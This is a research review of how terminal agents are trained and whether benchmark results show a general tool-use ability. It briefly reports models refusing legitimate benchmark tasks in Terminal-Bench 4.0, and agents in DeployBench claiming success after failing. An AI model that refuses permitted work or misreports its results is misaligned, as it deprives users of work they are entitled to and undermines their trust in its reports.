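Pi and colleagues released Nemotron-Terminal in February 2026. They trained Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters to imitate 490,520 runs by DeepSeek-V3.2 on Terminus-2.

Just under half of the runs came from existing problems: 162,692 in mathematics, 31,960 in programming and 31,661 in bug fixing. Adapting them to the terminal took little work. For a mathematics problem, Pi and colleagues added an instruction to save the answer in a particular file. The adapted tasks had no verifiers.

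The other 264,207 runs used synthetic tasks. In 124,366 of these runs, a language model had based the task on an existing problem, such as a scientific computing exercise. In the other 139,841, it had combined several basic skills, usually three to five, into a new task in one of nine domains. These were data processing, data querying, data science, software engineering, security, debugging, scientific computing, file operations and dependency management. The appendix lists system administration instead of dependency management, so it is unclear which of the two the models practised.

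Training raised the 32B model's pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 3.4% to 27.4%. The 14B model rose from 4.0% to 20.2% and the 8B model from 2.5% to 13.0%. The framework was the same before and after, so the training almost certainly caused these gains. To find out which data mattered, Pi and colleagues trained the 8B model on different parts of the collection:

| Training data for the 8B model | Runs | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
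|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.5% |
| Adapted mathematics | 162,692 | 5.4% |
| Adapted programming | 31,960 | 6.3% |
| Adapted bug fixes | 31,661 | 7.0% |
| All adapted problems | 226,313 | 9.7% |
| Synthetic, from existing problems | 124,366 | 6.2% |
| Synthetic, from skills | 139,841 | 12.4% |
| All synthetic tasks | 264,207 | 12.4% |
| Everything | 490,520 | 13.0% |

Most of these scores have a margin of error of about two points, so the order of the three adapted sources is uncertain. The skill-based tasks were clearly the most useful, and adding 350,000 other runs to them raised the score by only 0.6 points. Training on the adapted problems first and the synthetic tasks afterwards scored 10.4%, which was no better than mixing them.

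### Gains by category

Pi and colleagues also give results by Terminal-Bench category. These are the categories with at least three tasks, apart from a small machine-learning category and one for unlabelled tasks:

| Category | Tasks | Qwen3-32B | Nemotron-Terminal-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 24 | 5.0% | 31.7% |
| System administration | 9 | 6.7% | 31.1% |
| Security | 8 | 2.5% | 27.5% |
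| Data science | 8 | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Scientific computing | 7 | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Data processing | 4 | 5.0% | 50.0% |
| File operations | 4 | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Model training | 4 | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Debugging | 3 | 0.0% | 33.3% |

The gains don't closely match the training domains. Scientific computing and file operations were training domains, but the model ended at 0% and 5% on them. It reached 50% on model training, which was not a separate training domain. A third of all the runs were mathematics problems, yet the model solved none of the mathematics tasks. The practice problems may have been too different from the test, since solving a mathematics problem and saving the answer takes little terminal work.

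Most categories are too small for firm conclusions. If the model's true pass rate in scientific computing were 27.4%, the same as its overall average, it would still fail all seven tasks about 11% of the time. The debugging gain is based on only three tasks.

Pi and colleagues' categories also don't match TerminalWorld's. Their instructions for generating tasks put build systems under software engineering, shell automation under system administration and profiling under debugging, so their results can't show whether practice in building helps more than practice in scripting.

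### Adjusting the difficulty and the mix

Shen and colleagues designed SETA, published in July 2026, to produce tasks of suitable difficulty for reinforcement learning. They first used language models to turn forum answers, data-science notebooks and NL2Bash commands into 3,255 tasks with verifiers. They then measured how well Qwen3-8B did on each task and made new versions:

- If the model usually succeeded, they added steps or constraints.
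- If it succeeded up to half the time, they kept the difficulty about the same but changed the setting or the tools. For example, a task might switch from `systemd`, which manages background services, to the older `init.d`.
- If it never succeeded but made some progress, they removed steps or special cases.

This added 1,312 tasks. The model's median score rose from 6% to 38% on the tasks made easier and fell from 83% to 69% on those made harder. Only 60% of the tasks meant to become harder did so.

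SETA also gives partial credit. An attempt's score is the fraction of tests it passes, plus 0.2 if it passes them all. This raised the share of tasks with useful differences between attempts from 49% to 86%. Partial credit should help because many failures are near misses. *FACET* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 54% of its teacher model's failed runs missed only one or two checks.

The final mix of categories is still uneven, with 35.8% of tasks in system administration and 7.8% in software engineering. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 560 of the tasks, and its average score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 3.1% to 10.7%, with the best of eight runs reaching 12%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much stronger model, rose from 40% to 43%, which could be due to chance.

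Training on SETA also helped with other tasks. Given four attempts per task, Qwen3-8B went from solving 1 to 6 of the 15 tasks in CompileBench, a test of building software. It went from 6 to 12 of 80 small program repairs, and from 15 to 24 of 100 translations from C to Rust. The CompileBench gain is surprising given how little of the dataset is software engineering, but it is uncertain. Even if the trained model solved the same task as before plus five more, two equally good models would produce such a one-sided result about one time in 16.

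The model may have learned general habits that suit building software. In a task to install and configure the web server Nginx, the original model passed one of the eight tests. The trained model passed all eight after it adapted to a missing `sudo` command, an invalid configuration and a container without `systemd`. The build-repair loop also requires responding to errors in this way. However, Shen and colleagues trained only on the finished mix, so their results don't show whether changing the difficulty or the categories helped.

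### Training in one domain and testing in another

The best evidence on transfer comes from Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, who compared 95 sources of practice tasks. For each source, they trained a copy of Qwen3-8B on 10,000 runs, keeping the teacher, framework and training settings the same. They tested the copies on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and on 100 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-Bench-Verified:

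| Source of practice tasks | Bug fixing | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 1.5% |
| SWE-Smith (injected bugs) | 32.3% | 6.4% |
| Super User (computer questions) | 13.3% | 10.9% |
| Tezos (cryptocurrency questions) | 16.3% | 9.4% |
| AgentTuning-OS (lowest-ranked source) | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Practice partly carried over in both directions between bug fixing and Terminal-Bench tasks. SWE-Smith raised the bug-fixing score by 27 points and the Terminal-Bench score by 5. The Super User questions raised them by 8 and 9 points respectively. Even the highly specialised Tezos questions raised both scores. The top sources are the best of 95, so their scores probably include some luck.

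Some of the improvement could come from learning Terminus-2's reply format, which is difficult for small models. But the copy trained on the AgentTuning-OS runs was presumably taught the same format, and it did worse than the untrained model, so the choice of tasks must matter too.

Raoof and colleagues also compared eight sources of reinforcement learning tasks, each time starting with a model that scored 23.7% on bug fixing and 6.7% on Terminal-Bench. The best source raised the scores to 35.7% and 13.5%. Its tasks involved writing short Python functions, without exploring files or keeping track of a shell. Translating English into Bash commands looks much closer to terminal work, but after training on it the model's bug-fixing score fell to 21.0% and its Terminal-Bench score stayed at 6.7%. Raoof and colleagues attribute the Python tasks' success to their moderate difficulty and reliable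 environments. Agents may therefore improve more in a domain by training on good tasks from another domain than on poor tasks from the same one.

Ivison and colleagues' results suggest that a balanced mix of domains helps only a little. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on different datasets with the same reinforcement-learning method. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the model scored 20.5% before training, 27.3% after training on SWE-Smith and 29.6% after training on their own balanced dataset. The last two scores are only about one standard error apart. On an easier set of terminal tasks, the balanced dataset led by 5.4 points, or about two standard errors. The datasets also differ in difficulty and in the quality of their verifiers, so even this lead may not be due to the balance of domains.

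These are controlled experiments, but their scores cover whole benchmarks and don't separate building from scripting. *Meta-Task* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a task generator that could help separate them, with 39 categories that include compilation, shell scripting, debugging, monitoring and optimisation. Researchers could train one copy of a model on building and another on scripting, using the same number of runs at similar difficulty, and then test both copies in every domain.

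### From terminal runs to mathematics and databases

*Terminal-World* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, May 2026), which is separate from the TerminalWorld benchmark, describes models trained only on terminal runs. Its tasks come from agent skills, which are written guides to particular procedures that people share online. The researchers turned 1,000 of these guides, and combinations of them, into 5,723 tasks. They gave the teacher model advice based on the guides but removed it before training the student model.

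The 32B model passed 31.5% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, compared with 27.0% for Nemotron-Terminal in the same test, a difference of four tasks. It had about 1% as much training data. Cheng and colleagues also tested it on problems from outside terminal work:

| Test | Qwen3-32B | Terminal-World-32B | Nemotron-Terminal-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 60.0% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 43.3% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
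| DABench (data analysis) | 44.5% | 83.5% | 81.5% |
| TableBench (questions about tables) | 26.5% | 71.5% | 72.5% |
| BIRD (database queries) | 6.5% | 49.5% | 52.5% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that terminal training develops problem-solving skills that carry over to other subjects. But they converted all five tests into terminal tasks. In BIRD, for example, the agent had to open a database, run a query and save the result to a particular file. Qwen3-32B may already have known enough mathematics and SQL but struggled to use a terminal. Three other 32B models, each trained on different terminal data, scored between 49.5% and 52.5% on BIRD. Their similar scores would make sense if training had taught all of them to use a terminal.

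The experiment is good evidence that terminal skills carry over to new subjects, but not that they improve work outside the terminal. Testing the models on the same questions without a terminal, before and after training, would show whether their mathematics or SQL had improved.

Terminal-World also includes a better test of whether agents learn from failed runs. Pi and colleagues found that the 8B model's score fell from 12.4% to 5.1% when they kept only successful synthetic runs, but this also removed two-thirds of the data. Cheng and colleagues compared two smaller sets of equal size, and their 8B model scored 12.4% when the set included failures and 10.1% when it didn't. Failed runs may teach an agent to recover from mistakes, but the difference was only two tasks.

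Pan and colleagues got a higher score by discarding 36% of their runs, mostly ones that were too short or whose task revealed too much. This doesn't conflict with the other results, because all of their runs were successful, including the ones they discarded.

### Tools rarely seen in training

Agents might also fail with certain tools because those tools rarely appeared in their training. Several results fit this idea. In over half of TerminalWorld's failed runs, the agent never used the specialised tool in the reference solution. Agents also did worse on Java and Go bugs than on Python bugs, and they struggled with AgentScript until they had a good guide to the language.

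All of this evidence is correlational. Rare tools may also have poorer documentation and appear in harder tasks, and either could cause the failures. Unfamiliarity with tools explains individual failures better than the gap between domains. An agent may never have practised with the DjVu utility `cjb2`, but `bash` and `awk` are among the most common command-line tools. Unfamiliar tools could explain the low scripting rate only if many scripting tasks depend on more obscure programs.

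The Tezos result shows that practice on an obscure subject can help with ordinary tasks. It doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is correct, because the hypothesis is about how agents with ordinary practice handle an obscure tool.

SETA's altered tasks could provide a more direct test, because many of them involve similar work with different tools. If pass rates fell whenever a rare tool replaced a common one, and rose whenever a common tool replaced a rare one, familiarity would be a likely cause. It would be even better to train two copies of a model on the same data, give only one of them extra practice with a rare tool, and compare them on new tasks that need that tool.

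Measuring a model's familiarity with a tool would be difficult. Researchers can count the different commands in published practice runs, and Cheng and colleagues' runs contain 1,939. But a model may also have read about a command in a manual or forum during its original training, so a command missing from the practice runs isn't necessarily new to it.

### What laboratories do not publish

Outsiders can't make such counts for the leading laboratories' models because, as Pi and colleagues note, the data mixtures behind the best terminal agents are largely undisclosed. Publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal what it was trained on. Raoof and colleagues point out that the report on DeepSeek-V4, an open model, has more than 50 pages but only two paragraphs on training data. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is one of the eight models behind TerminalWorld's averages, and outsiders can't tell whether it practised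 building more than scripting.

The controlled comparisons of data sources used models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, which could improve a lot by learning basics such as following the reply format and checking output. Leading models already do these things well, so they may depend more on practice in each domain, or on good general practice of any kind. A laboratory could test this by leaving one domain out of its training data and measuring which pass rates fall.

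## What uneven performance means for claims of general tool-use ability

Current models can operate most command-line interfaces well, but they still fail at much of the work people do through them. The domain gaps in TerminalWorld are weak evidence against a general ability to use tools, because a model with one general ability would also score lower where the tasks are harder. Stronger evidence is when one model outperforms another on one kind of work but does worse on a different kind, as some results from late 2026 show.

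### Three meanings of general tool use

A claim that models have a general ability to use tools can mean at least three things:

- **Operating an interface.** The model can write valid commands for any command-line program, read the output and respond to errors. Frequent malformed commands, or error messages that the model can't get past, would count against this.
- **Learning an unfamiliar tool.** The model can discover that a suitable tool exists, work out how to use it and prefer it to a worse one. The claim would be in trouble if a model did a job well with a familiar tool but failed with an equally good new one, even with a manual.
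- **Finishing work in any domain.** The model reaches the required result whatever the subject. A domain in which it usually fails fair tasks, which competent people can do under the same conditions, would count against this.

A model could be excellent at operating interfaces and still be poor at finishing work, just as a person can know every menu in a spreadsheet program and not know how to value a company. Chu and colleagues infer "a lack of general tool-use ability" from TerminalWorld's domain gaps without separating these two abilities, and their pass rates measure only finished work.

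### What single calls show

Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that agents can operate an interface. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, they tested four models on 729 tasks in three business platforms: ServiceNow (IT support), GitLab (software projects) and ERPNext (orders, stock and accounts). The agents had a terminal but no ready-made tools for the platforms, so they had to work out which requests to send to each platform's API, the interface it offers to other programs. They completed between 72.7% and 78.7% of the tasks, depending on the model.

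Bechard and colleagues then examined every call that Claude Sonnet 4.6 made on the 330 ServiceNow tasks. Nearly all were `curl` commands, which send requests over a network. Errors were about as common in successful runs as in failed ones. In one run, the agent's first requests to order an iPad failed because of misplaced quotation marks and wrong addresses, so it saved the request in a temporary file, tried other addresses and completed the order. Bechard and colleagues conclude that tasks fail because the agent stops making progress, not because its calls are unreliable.

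This is good evidence about operating an interface, although it covers one model on one platform. It doesn't show that the error-free calls were the right ones. Another task required an administrator to act as a different user. The agent found what looked like the correct address and received a reply that signalled success, but nothing changed, because ServiceNow stores this setting in browser cookies. Terminal agents failed all ten tasks of this type with each of the four models.

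Other results also show a wide gap between successful tool calls and completed tasks. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, which tested agents with only a shell, 92.1% of calls succeeded in a simulated software company and 91.1% succeeded on professional tasks from banking, consulting and law. The agents completed about 49% of the software-company tasks and 29% of the professional tasks. Call success rates were almost identical, so they can't explain the 20-point difference in task completion. Failures on the professional tasks mostly involved missed requirements, misapplied rules or definitions, and wrong numbers or formats.

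*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 30 agent benchmarks and found a similar pattern. The best agents had largely mastered tests of function calling, in which a model picks a tool and supplies its arguments. Office workflows were the hardest group.

Scoring rules may account for part of that gap. One legal benchmark in the collection has 1,000 tasks with an average of about 60 checks each, and an agent passes a task only if it passes every check. An agent that passed each check 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass a task with 60 checks about 5% of the time.

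### Learning a tool during the work

Bechard and colleagues also tested whether agents could learn a platform as they used it. They let Claude Sonnet 4.6 save notes after each task and read them in later ones. The success rate rose by 5.3 percentage points on ERPNext, 3.4 on ServiceNow and 1.6 on GitLab. These gains may be partly due to chance, because they are small and the agent went through the tasks only once, in a fixed order. The average cost per task fell more convincingly, by 44% on ServiceNow and 24% on ERPNext, because the agent no longer had to rediscover how each platform worked.

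Most of the notes recorded details that the agent could hardly have guessed. In ERPNext, for example, it found that the setting `so_required=1` allows invoices without a sales order, although the name suggests the opposite. The agent wrote 25 files of notes about ERPNext and only two about GitLab, probably because it already knew GitLab well from training.

Official manuals helped less consistently. Sonnet 4.6 improved from 67.6% to 72.3% on ERPNext when it had access to them, but fell from 73.6% to 67.3% on ServiceNow. Bechard and colleagues attribute the difference to how the manuals are written. ERPNext's pages explain how to create and manage each kind of record, while ServiceNow's mostly describe the web interface or list every possible request. The stronger Claude Opus 4.6 did about equally well on ERPNext with and without the manual.

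So agents can learn at least some unfamiliar interfaces, but these tasks didn't test whether they would find the right tool among many, because they knew from the start that they had to use the platform's API. In TerminalWorld, by contrast, an agent with hundreds of installed programs never tried the two DjVu utilities that would have solved its task.

To test learning more directly, researchers could change a common utility's name and options, give agents a manual, and compare their results with those for the original. The tasks would be the same, so any drop in performance would come from the unfamiliar tool.

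### A model with only one ability

Psychologists have long had a way to ask whether one ability can explain a set of test results. The Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty *b*. Here the test-takers are agents and the questions are tasks. The predicted chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*)).

When an agent's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. The chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit higher than difficulty and 88% when it is two units higher, and falls to 12% when ability is two units lower. Because the chance depends only on this difference, an agent with more ability should have a better chance on every task.

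An agent with a single general ability can still have very uneven pass rates if tasks are harder in some domains than in others. In TerminalWorld, models passed an average of 78.1% of building tasks and 39.1% of scripting tasks. If all tasks within a domain are equally hard, these rates put the models' average ability, on a log-odds scale, 1.27 units above the difficulty of building tasks and 0.44 units below the difficulty of scripting tasks. Scripting tasks that were 1.71 units harder would therefore produce the whole gap, even if the models had no special weakness in scripting.

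If every model does worse at scripting, the tasks may be hard for anyone, or all the models may share a weakness. Telling which is true requires a measure of difficulty other than these models' pass rates, such as how well people or a different kind of agent do on the same tasks.

Bechard and colleagues found that terminal agents completed an average of only 39% of the tasks that involved reading charts on a ServiceNow dashboard. Browser agents, which could see the charts, did no better, at 36%, so these tasks seem to be hard in themselves. On tasks that required acting as another user, browser agents succeeded 95% of the time and terminal agents never did, which points to a specific weakness of working through a terminal.

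### Why an accurate prediction may say little about ability

The Stanford AIMS Lab fitted a version of the Rasch model to 5,785 results from seven agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. It used 80% of the results to estimate the agents' abilities and the tasks' difficulties, then predicted the rest with an AUC of 0.883. This means there is an 88.3% chance that the model gave a randomly chosen successful attempt better odds than a randomly chosen failed one, compared with 50% for guessing.

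Much of the accuracy may come from estimates of how hard each task is, so it may be weaker evidence for a single ability than it appears. The lab split individual results, rather than whole tasks, between fitting and testing, so the fitting set had an average of about 52 results per task. The model rarely, if ever, had to predict the difficulty of a new task.

A simple example shows how far this can go. Suppose that all agents are equally good, that half of the tasks are easy, with a 90% pass rate, and that the other half are hard, with a 10% pass rate. A prediction based only on the task would have an AUC of 0.90:

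- In 81% of pairs, the success comes from an easy task and the failure from a hard one, so the prediction ranks them correctly.
- In 18%, both come from the same kind of task, so the prediction is a tie and counts as half right.
- In 1%, the success comes from a hard task and the failure from an easy one, so the ranking is wrong.

The total is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, slightly more than the AIMS Lab's figure, although the agents in this example don't differ.

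To find out what the ability scores add, researchers need to compare the Rasch model with a baseline that uses only each task's average success rate. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) includes such a baseline for predicting how new agents will perform. If the baseline reached 0.88 on the same Terminal-Bench results, the ability scores would add almost nothing to the predictions.

Even a large contribution wouldn't show that one ability is enough. The Rasch model gives each agent a single number, so it can't be used to detect several distinct abilities in one agent. In *CWE-bench* (2026), every agent attempted all 250 security tasks four times, and the fitted abilities ranked the agents in the same order as their pass rates. A better test would give each agent a separate ability for each domain and check whether those abilities predicted its results on new tasks more accurately than a single ability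 did.

Fitted ability and difficulty scores can also reflect other factors. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) points out that a task's difficulty score may reflect a strict verifier or a barely feasible task, and that an agent's ability score may partly reflect its framework. The paper's Rasch model had an AUC of 0.937, but on results the researchers had already used to fit it.

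### Common factors across benchmarks

Factor analysis starts with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and looks for a small number of hidden factors that would explain why scores on some benchmarks rise and fall together. It doesn't assume a single ability in advance, but if models that do well on one benchmark do well on all the others, a single factor will explain most of the variation.

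A strong common factor is easy to find when the models differ greatly in overall quality. Among children aged 5 to 15, better readers also tend to run faster, because older children are better at both. This doesn't mean reading and running depend on the same skill. Newer and larger language models likewise tend to be better at many things at once, so a table that includes both old and new models will probably show a strong common factor even if the skills are separate.

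Krsteski and colleagues used their collection to derive an overall capability score for each model. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.84 with a separate index from the research group Epoch AI, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This suggests that one overall score captures a lot about a model, but averages over whole benchmarks can hide differences between tasks. Krsteski and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies of individual tasks or questions. One, BenchScope, found about five times as many hidden dimensions as an analysis of overall scores. The other found that models with identical accuracy could disagree on 16% to 66% of the questions.

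The selection of models in a test can change how much the choice of model appears to matter. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on everyday tasks, reported results in November 2026 for 12 models on up to five frameworks. Among the 11 models that ran on all five, the choice of model explained 95.7% of the variation in average scores. Those models' scores ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%, so even a large effect of the framework would have looked small beside the differences between models. Among the five best models, the share explained by the choice of model fell to 65.6%. This analysis compares frameworks rather than skills, but a common factor would also look stronger in a more varied group of models, for the same statistical reason.

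### The weak correlation with Terminal-Bench

Chu and colleagues also argue against a general ability by pointing to the weak correlation between scores on TerminalWorld and Terminal-Bench 2.0, which was 0.20 across their eight models. They take this as evidence that TerminalWorld measures distinct abilities, especially finding and using specialised tools.

Eight models are far too few to support this. To estimate the uncertainty of a correlation *r*, we can convert it to

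*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* models. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95% interval from −0.59 to 0.79. The scores are therefore compatible with a strong positive relationship, none at all or a fairly strong negative one.

The two sets of scores also come from different conditions. All the TerminalWorld runs used Terminus-2, while the Terminal-Bench scores were the developers' own best official figures. GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench with Codex CLI and a very high reasoning setting, but 53.5% on TerminalWorld with Terminus-2 and a medium setting. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.7 also changed frameworks. Recalculating the correlation from the published scores shows how much it depends on the choice of models:

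| Models included | Number | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 0.20 | −0.59 to 0.79 |
| Without GPT-5.5 | 7 | 0.57 | −0.32 to 0.93 |
| Without MiniMax M2.7 | 7 | −0.18 | −0.82 to 0.67 |
| Without either | 6 | 0.18 | −0.74 to 0.86 |
| Only those on Terminus-2 in both tests | 5 | 0.49 | −0.69 to 0.96 |

GPT-5.5 can reasonably be left out because both its framework and its reasoning setting changed, but the resulting correlation of 0.57 is no more reliable than the original 0.20. It depends heavily on MiniMax M2.7, which had the lowest score on both tests. The correlation ranges from −0.18 to 0.57 depending on which model is removed, so these data neither support nor refute a common ability.

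The models' TerminalWorld scores also ranged only from 49.0% to 62.5%, so random variation of a few points could reorder many of them. This would weaken the correlation even if both benchmarks measured the same thing.

### Harder tasks, similar order

Absolute scores can collapse when the tasks change. Claude Fable 5 passed 83.8% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 but only 33.8% in version 3.0. The other models for which Terminal-Bench published both scores fell even further:

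| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% |

The new scores show that Fable 5's apparent ability to do most command-line work, as suggested by the older scores, depended on which tasks were tested. They don't show that its success on the old tasks was narrow or accidental, because version 3.0 was designed to include harder work from a wider range of fields.

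The order of the models changed much less. Of the 15 pairs, 12 kept the same order, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.94, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 0.99. On the Rasch scale, each model's score fell by between 2.3 and 2.9 units, roughly what we would expect if the models kept the same relative abilities and met harder tasks. However, the same team built both versions, so both may favour the same kinds of model.

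The order also held up in scientific work. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks that researchers contributed from their own work, in fields from neuroscience to engineering. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 30.0%. The benchmark shares five models with Terminal-Bench 3.0, and they came out in the same order on both:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Terminal-Bench-Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4% | 22.4% |
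| Claude Fable 5 | 33.8% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.1% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20.8% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.3% | 3.3% |

If the two rankings were unrelated, the chance of an exact match would be 1 in 120. Some models are nearly tied, so the exact match is partly luck, but the large differences clearly persist. The low scores are weaker evidence of how well agents do in science generally, because reviewers accepted only 70 of 920 proposed tasks and screened out those that leading agents could already solve easily.

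Some failures have little to do with a model's ability or a task's difficulty. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, most of the remaining errors occurred because a model refused the task or exceeded its limit on the length of a reply. The benchmark's maintainers removed two tasks because of refusals. If refusals are concentrated in one domain, such as security, they can lower that domain's pass rate without showing that the model couldn't do the work.

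### When models swap places

A single ability can't explain why one agent outperforms another in one domain but does worse than it in a different domain. A domain's difficulty can lower every agent's scores, but it shouldn't change which agent scores higher. Reversals in ranking are therefore better evidence of separate abilities than unequal pass rates are, provided the reversals are too large to be due to chance.

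The reversal in TerminalWorld is too small. Kimi K2.6 passed three more scripting tasks than Claude Opus 4.7, out of about 32. Two tests from November 2026 show a larger one. ShellBench covers everyday jobs such as planning a trip or checking a bill, while Liu and colleagues' Accelerate Bench, which the section on performance optimisation describes, measures how much agents can speed up programs. Three agents appear in both, with the same frameworks:

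| Agent | Speeding up programs (Accelerate Bench) | Everyday tasks (ShellBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 on Claude Code | 67.4% | 41.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 on Claude Code | 59.4% | 45.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra on Codex | 47.2% | 64.7% |

The two columns measure different things, so only the order within each is meaningful, and one order is the exact reverse of the other. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Sonnet 5.5 in ShellBench is more than three standard errors. The Accelerate Bench result is less certain because it covers only 32 programs. Reasoning settings don't seem to explain the reversal. ShellBench's scores are averages over three settings, and at the highest one Sonnet 5.5 improved far more than GPT-6 Astra but was still about 15 points behind across all the frameworks.

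Some of the gap between GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models may reflect how they report their work rather than how well they do it, because ShellBench's marking is strict. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that support its choice. Agents picked the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts but passed only 152, and 331 failed solely because they didn't name the required files. When Koc and colleagues ignored the rules about citing sources and avoiding outdated information, Codex rose from fourth to first among the five frameworks.

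Two models can also swap ranks on the same tasks when the framework changes. GPT-6 Astra was 4.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on the Pi framework but 7.6 points behind on Claude Code. A change in ranking between domains is therefore convincing only if it appears on several frameworks.

The results are consistent with models having both a general ability and separate skills, with the balance depending on which models and tasks we compare. Large differences in overall quality tend to carry over from one benchmark to another, as they did from Terminal-Bench 2.1 to 3.0 and to scientific work. Among the leading models, whose overall quality is similar, strengths in particular kinds of work can matter more.

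### The unevenness of human specialists

People's skill with tools also varies across domains. A database administrator may never have profiled a C program, but few would conclude that the administrator can't use tools. If we expect an agent to match specialists in every domain, we are asking for more than any one person can do.

TerminalWorld unintentionally sets a standard that no single person could be expected to meet across all its tasks. Many different people made the recordings behind those tasks, so each reference solution probably comes from someone who knew that particular job well.

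Professional benchmarks also match people to their specialities. Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) worked with 172 investment bankers to create the 100 tasks in *BankerToolBench*, such as valuing a company or preparing a client presentation. Each banker wrote tasks in their area of expertise, and people took five hours on average to complete one. The best of nine models, GPT-5.4, met just over half of the marking criteria, and the bankers judged none of its work ready to send to a client.

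Lau and colleagues suspected that missing professional knowledge was part of the problem, and scores rose when they added explanations of banking conventions and formatting to the prompts. But 41% of the failures they identified in GPT-5.4's runs involved faulty code or spreadsheet formulas, so the problem wasn't only a lack of banking knowledge. The models tested are also several generations old.

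Neither benchmark shows how unevenly a single person would perform across domains, because nobody tested the bankers or the people in the recordings outside their own fields. A fair comparison would give the same people tasks from every domain, with the same tools, time limits and access to manuals as the agents. Both would have time to practise, since a person who fails with an unfamiliar tool may become competent within days. Researchers would also record how often people and agents recognise that a task is beyond them, since agents in DeployBench often reported success after failing.

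### What a fair general claim would report

Researchers who claim that an agent has general tool-use ability should specify whether they mean that it can operate interfaces, learn new tools or complete tasks. If they mean that it can complete tasks, they should report the pass rate and number of tasks in each domain, including the weakest, along with the framework and settings. They should choose the domains before seeing the results and, where possible, keep some tasks and tools out of the model's training.

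Anyone claiming that an agent has general tool-use ability should also report how consistently it succeeds. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts in ShellBench. When it tried a task three times at the same reasoning setting, it succeeded at least once 75.1% of the time but all three times only 48.8% of the time. The 75.1% figure is more relevant to a user who can check the results and try again, and the 48.8% figure to one who can't.

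An average can also hide which jobs an agent does reliably. Bechard and colleagues tested agents on 33 types of ServiceNow task, each with ten versions that differed only in details such as names and dates. With Claude Opus 4.6, the terminal agent completed 78.7% of the tasks and handled all ten versions of 40.6% of the types. If every task had been equally likely to fail, it would have handled all ten versions of only about 9% of the types. The agent was therefore dependable at some types of task and poor at others, even within one platform and with one tool. A company automating a particular job would need the results for that type of task, because the overall success rate could be badly misleading.
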